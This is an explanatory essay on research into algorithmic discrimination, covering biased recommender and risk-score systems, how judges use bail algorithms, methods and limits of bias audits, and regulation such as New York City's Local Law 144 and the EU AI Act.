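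In a second experiment, 753 white men preferred their own group by 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, but neither figure was statistically significant. The algorithms trained on these choices still favored own-group recommendations, by 1.9 and 3.3 places. Algorithms average over many choices, which removes noise, and ranking can then turn a tiny difference into a large one. If people choose 18.0% of own-group items and 17.8% of otherwise identical items from other groups, a strict ranking puts every own-group item first.

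The researchers then audited Facebook. They had 662 American users share their screens over Zoom and rate how much they wanted to see the posts from people that appeared near the top of their News Feed. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers detected no gap in People You May Know, the friend-suggestion feature, which people say they use more deliberately. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the News Feed gap was 1.11 places. They again detected no gap in friend suggestions, but with only 200 participants they could have missed a moderate one.

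The two Facebook products differ in more than how quickly people use them, and the researchers could not examine the inner workings of either. The evidence that haste causes the bias therefore comes mainly from the lab experiments, but in the second experiment, hurried people were no more biased than unhurried ones. As a remedy, Agan and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of users about what they want to see, predicting where clicks differ from those preferences, and adjusting the rankings for everyone. They did not try this on a live platform.

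*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023), which Mullainathan also co-wrote, extends the argument to any algorithm that learns from people's behavior but is supposed to reflect what they want or know. An algorithm trained on radiologists' reports, for example, learns from what they write when tired as well as when alert. Some research suggests that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, but developers typically don't collect data on how long the radiologist had been working.

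More data of the same kind would not solve this. Giving more weight to slow, careful behavior would help, but removing all of the bias would require a mathematical model of how haste changes people's choices. Kleinberg and colleagues write that most of the necessary methods are "not yet developed". This narrows the 2019 argument. The health developer could change its label because it had data on patients' illnesses, but no database records what a Facebook user would want on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues still think partial corrections are worthwhile. Search engines, for instance, already adjust for people's habit of clicking on whatever is at the top.

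### How judges use the scores

Even fully correcting a risk score may not correct the decisions people make with it. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a pretrial risk score and recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the release rate for these defendants would have risen 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose four points, from 63% to 67%.

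According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. Correcting the score alone would not have prevented this, because the judges treated defendants with the same recommendation differently.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) isolates the effect of the recommendation by using data from Kentucky, where judges had risk scores before June 2011 but received no recommendations based on them. For defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, a lenient recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to forgo money bail, probably because a judge who follows official advice gets less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. This offers some support for Mullainathan's belief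 in central fixes, since a state can change what many judges do by rewriting a recommendation once.

Judges who overrule an algorithm usually make worse decisions than it does. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who were free to ignore an algorithm's advice. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's digest of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% were both more accurate and fairer. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that elections also affect whether judges follow such advice. Just before the vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain,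 but they soon returned to normal, and defendants' misconduct changed little.

These findings support Mullainathan's low opinion of human prediction, but they also weaken forecasts such as his New York bail simulation. That simulation assumed that judges would follow the algorithm's ranking. In a WIRED story reposted by Low (2019), Albright called for putting as much effort into training people to use predictions as into the predictions themselves. An official at Kentucky's pretrial agency said the agency already talked to judges about implicit bias in interpreting the scores, though Mullainathan expects little from such training.

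## Who can audit an algorithm, and who can make its owner fix it

The health study depended on inside access that few researchers get. Mullainathan said in his March 2019 talk that researchers typically have to test products such as Google's image search from the outside. Eight days after his column appeared, Cathy O'Neil, who audits AI systems, told Axios that "we citizens have no power to even examine or scrutinize these algorithms". Axios also reported that companies were tightening access, citing intellectual property.

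Outsiders can sometimes test a product without its owner's help. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes how journalists at a Bavarian broadcaster tested Retorio, a tool that scores job applicants from videos. When they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to a video, the applicant's score rose sharply. Such a test can show that a tool reacts to something irrelevant, but it would have missed the bias in the health algorithm, which showed up only in a comparison with medical records.

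Mullainathan later acknowledged that access was a problem. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, write that algorithms are easier to audit than people "given access to them", but that defendants often cannot see the algorithms courts use to assess them. They think this strains the constitutional right to confront one's accuser. Strandburg (2026) offers courts a framework for evaluating secrecy claims and ordering limited disclosure, and argues that complexity does not excuse companies from all disclosure, because even an inscrutable algorithm allows some kinds.

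### What an audit can measure

Access to an algorithm is of little use if auditors run the wrong test. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) sets out the principle behind résumé audits, which is that an employer directly discriminates against a Black applicant only if her race causes it to treat her worse.

The philosopher Lily Hu criticized this method in an October 2019 essay for Phenomenal World (2019), two months before the column. She argues that race is not an attribute that an experimenter can switch while the rest of a person's life stays the same, because it also affects things like schooling and grades. Jessica, in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML...*, a 2023 blog post, quotes Hu's example of Jamal, a student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart could be any of three Gregs:

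- one at the same school with a 3.7
- one at the same school with a 3.9, which adjusts for the average gap in grades between Black and white students there
- one at a mostly white school nearby with a 3.82, which adjusts for the national gap

Suppose an employer calls back everyone with a GPA of at least 3.8. Jamal and the first Greg are both rejected, so a résumé audit comparing those two finds no discrimination, but the other two Gregs get calls. More data would not settle which Greg is the fair comparison, so someone has to decide.

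Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out that the choice has legal consequences. Researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating someone differently because of race, so their studies can decide whether a claim succeeds in court. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) gives an example from policing. A National Academy of Sciences report noted abundant evidence of racial disparities but said there was often little data on whether race had influenced the police "in a causal sense".

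Hu's objection does not refute the 2004 résumé experiment, which showed that employers reacted to the names, whatever else race involves. Her argument matters most when an audit finds no discrimination, since the employer may still be rewarding advantages that white applicants have because of their race. Her argument therefore weakens Mullainathan's claim that an investigator can simply change an algorithm's input and read the output.

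It is a weaker objection to the health study, which compared equally sick patients instead of imagining the same patient with a different race. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a general method of this kind for finding "unjustified" disparities between similarly qualified people, whether or not the decision-maker considered race. But an auditor still has to choose what counts as similar. Obermeyer and colleagues relied partly on recorded illnesses, which could understate how sick people are if they rarely see a doctor.

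Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, question a different kind of audit, in which a regulator checks what information an algorithm uses. They simulated mortgage pricing with data on Boston applicants from 1990, filling in the probabilities of default themselves. They found that withholding race may do little to close price gaps, because other facts about a borrower carry much of the same information. Withholding more facts can widen the gaps. For example, if a lender cannot consider rent payments, a reliable tenant with no credit history looks as risky as anyone else with no credit history.

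Reading the pricing formula may not help much either. Machine learning can combine many overlapping variables, and Gillis and Spiess argue that nobody can say which ones are "important" until the law defines importance. They propose that regulators instead run each lender's formula on the same set of applicants before the lender uses it.

An invented example shows why lenders' formulas should be compared on the same applicants. Two lenders both charge 5% to borrowers with good credit scores and 6% to the rest. At the first lender, half of Black and half of white borrowers pay the higher rate, so there is no racial gap. At the second, 60% of Black borrowers and 20% of white borrowers pay it, so the average rates are 5.6% and 5.2%. Both lenders use the same policy, so the difference in their racial gaps comes from their customers. Running both formulas on one test group would give identical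 results and show how much the policy disadvantages Black borrowers in that group.

Gillis and Spiess thus reach a conclusion close to Mullainathan's. A regulator cannot apply a human loan officer's judgment to a test group. In a series of mortgage cases around 2008, courts looked at the lenders' policy of giving brokers discretion and did not try to examine how individual brokers had set prices.

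Requiring algorithms simple enough for anyone to read would not necessarily help either. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) compared simple, fully transparent models with complex ones in consumer lending. It found that the complex models gave better results for both lenders and regulators if regulators targeted a specific problem, such as racial disparities.

### Bias audits and appeals

Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on algorithmic fairness, doubts that better bias audits would accomplish much. In an essay dated August 2025 and published in a 2026 book, he reviews a decade of efforts to make algorithms fair and judges them "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. The essay discusses the New York bail simulation but not Mullainathan's column.

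Narayanan's main example is hiring software, which vendors advertise as having passed bias audits. He knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. A tool that scored applicants at random would pass a bias audit, because it would select about the same share of every group. Applicants would still have to perform for a machine, sometimes by playing games such as deciding when to pop a virtual balloon. Employers mostly use these tools for low-paid jobs in stores and call centers, so lower-income people bear most of the burden, a disparity that an audit of a single tool cannot detect.

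Missing evidence does not prove that the tools fail, and Narayanan concedes that ordinary interviews are not very effective either. But Mullainathan's case for replacing a bad label depends on the company being able to predict something worth predicting. If it can't, a tool can pass the audit because its rejection rates are equal across groups, even though it rejects applicants for no good reason.

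Narayanan also argues that people need a way to appeal an algorithm's decision. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data, and given them no chance to contest the accusation. A scandal over one such system brought down the Dutch government in 2021. An audit of average error rates doesn't help a family that has been wrongly accused. Narayanan says it has been much harder to get organizations to provide appeals than to fix statistical disparities, partly because appeals require staff and organizations adopt algorithms to save on staff.

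He also sees a drawback in an algorithm's need for a written objective, which Mullainathan considers a strength. Public officials often work out what they value only by choosing between specific policies. If they have to state a goal in advance, the choice may fall to whoever argues most persistently, or to a programmer who picks whatever is convenient. Writing down the label lets an auditor see the choice, but it doesn't give the programmer authority to make it.

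Other parts of the review support Mullainathan. Narayanan agrees that bias is easier to measure in a centralized, automated system than in scattered human decisions. He also finds that in the few cases where the problem was a discriminatory algorithm, owners were generally willing to fix or mitigate it. Facebook changed how it delivers ads, and a British police force changed a risk tool after concerns that it unfairly flagged people from poorer neighborhoods.

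Narayanan believes none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and actual or threatened legal action. His third example, Amazon's résumé screener, fits this claim poorly, since Amazon had disbanded the team behind it before the press reported the story in 2018, and Mullainathan does not count scrapping the screener as a fix. The health developer cooperated after the researchers approached it privately, but it also knew they were going to publish.

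### What Mullainathan and his coauthors proposed

Mullainathan and his coauthors had already said that algorithms would not make discrimination easier to find without new rules. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) warn that algorithms as now applied can increase the risk of discrimination. They also argue that algorithms force people to specify their decisions more precisely, which gives investigators more to examine if the law lets them. The paper was published in December 2020 but grew out of a March 2019 conference, so it is not a reply to critics of the column.

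In his 2019 talk, Mullainathan said regulation should "force storage of all inputs". He added that if he wanted to discriminate and had to store everything, his first step would be to avoid using an algorithm. He meant this as praise for algorithms, but it also suggests that a disclosure rule could drive the worst employers back to human judgment, which is harder to audit.

*An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), which Mullainathan co-wrote, also reconsiders the health case. In 2019, he had concluded that the developer's choice of label was mostly a misunderstanding. The 2020 paper leaves open the possibility that cost was the correct target for profit-maximizing hospitals and insurers, and wrong only for society. In that case, a regulator would have to change their incentives.

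*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, by the same four economists and computer scientists, models how disclosure could help. Suppose an employer rejects everyone with a gap in their work history. The employer may have learned that such people quit sooner, or it may be using gaps to screen out mothers. A regulator who can't tell which is true risks banning a useful predictor if it forbids the practice, and allowing discrimination if it doesn't.

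Rambachan and colleagues would require the employer to disclose its data, its training procedure and the rule that turns predictions into decisions. The regulator could then check whether gaps in work history predict quitting. In their model, the regulator should let firms use any characteristic that predicts the outcome, including race or sex, and can force prejudiced and unprejudiced firms facing the same conditions to hire the same people, which reduces discrimination to zero.

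That result requires strong assumptions. Applicants who look the same on paper must be equally productive on average, whatever their group, and the regulator must want only to prevent discrimination, not to reduce other inequalities. Everyone must also agree on which outcome to predict. Rambachan and colleagues admit that people often don't, and give the health algorithm as an example. So the model shows how disclosure could help against a prejudiced employer, but a regulator can't use it to decide what to do about a company that openly prefers to predict cost.

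By 2021, Mullainathan was more critical of algorithms in practice. He and Ludwig write that those used in criminal justice have often been unhelpful and sometimes harmful, which they blame on "shoddy construction". Developers predict one outcome when judges care about several, or test a tool without accounting for information that judges have but the data omit. Agencies also allocate social programs by predicting who will commit crimes, when they should predict who would benefit. Vendors can sell flawed tools because buyers can't judge the product and no regulator requires rigorous trials first, as the Food and Drug Administration does for new medicines.

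They offer New York City as a counterexample. A research center they belong to helped the city replace a 2003 pretrial tool that showed signs of racial bias. The old tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new one, introduced in November 2019, recommended release for 83.9% and 83.5%. Although these recommendations were nearly equal, judges' decisions produced a three-point gap in favor of white defendants.

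This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because a city replaced a flawed tool. But New York also chose to release far more people, and it had help from researchers who wanted the new tool to be fair. The figures do not show whether more defendants missed court. Ludwig and Mullainathan themselves make "the right motivations and regulations" a condition of their optimism. The best argument for their side of the comparison is still their observation that hiring discrimination has changed little in the two decades since the résumé experiment.

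Mullainathan still expects algorithms to improve human decisions. *The AI Economist*, Simison's (2025) profile of him in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes his hopes for algorithms in job searches, bail and heart tests. Ludwig says in the profile that New York judges now use the team's tool. The profile does not cover biased algorithms, audits or regulation, so it does not show whether Mullainathan thinks his 2019 conditions have been met.

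### Regulation since 2019

Regulators put pressure on the health algorithm's developer almost immediately. In October 2019, New York State told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to stop using it unless the company could show that it was free of racial bias. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite the study in 2021 as an example of what designing for fairness can achieve, but they do not say whether hospitals received the corrected version or whether anyone independent tested it. Narayanan's list of repaired algorithms omits the case. The 84% improvement is therefore evidence that the developer could improve the algorithm, but it does not show that the developer put the improved version into use.

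New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, comes closer to the regulation Mullainathan wanted. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. It doesn't have to test whether the tool predicts job performance, and the law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool after a bad result.

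Few employers appear to have complied. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools, and outsiders can't easily check. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticized the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

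The city relied heavily on complaints, which work poorly for algorithms because rejected applicants seldom know how a tool scored them. *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, a 2025 review, raises the question of whether regulators should therefore intervene when companies design their tools. It also describes as unresolved whether the employer, the developer or the vendor is liable for a biased result.

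In health care, a federal rule finalized in 2024 bars providers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The general ban could still apply to the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but that algorithm did not use race, so a hospital that looked only for tools that do would have missed it. Gillis and Spiess had described the same weakness of checking inputs in lending.

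Federal policy on disparate impact has moved away from what Mullainathan's group recommended. In their 2019 law paper, they expected access to algorithms to help plaintiffs in disparate impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law, and that December the Justice Department repealed its own regulations applying the doctrine to organizations it funds. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring such cases under federal employment law. But they have to find the evidence themselves, without the well-funded federal auditors Mullainathan had in mind.

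The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further on paper. It classes many tools for hiring, credit and access to public services as high-risk, and requires their developers to examine training data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for these tools. Before that proposal, Narayanan wrote that the law's approach to accountability was comprehensive but that companies might respond with "compliance theater".
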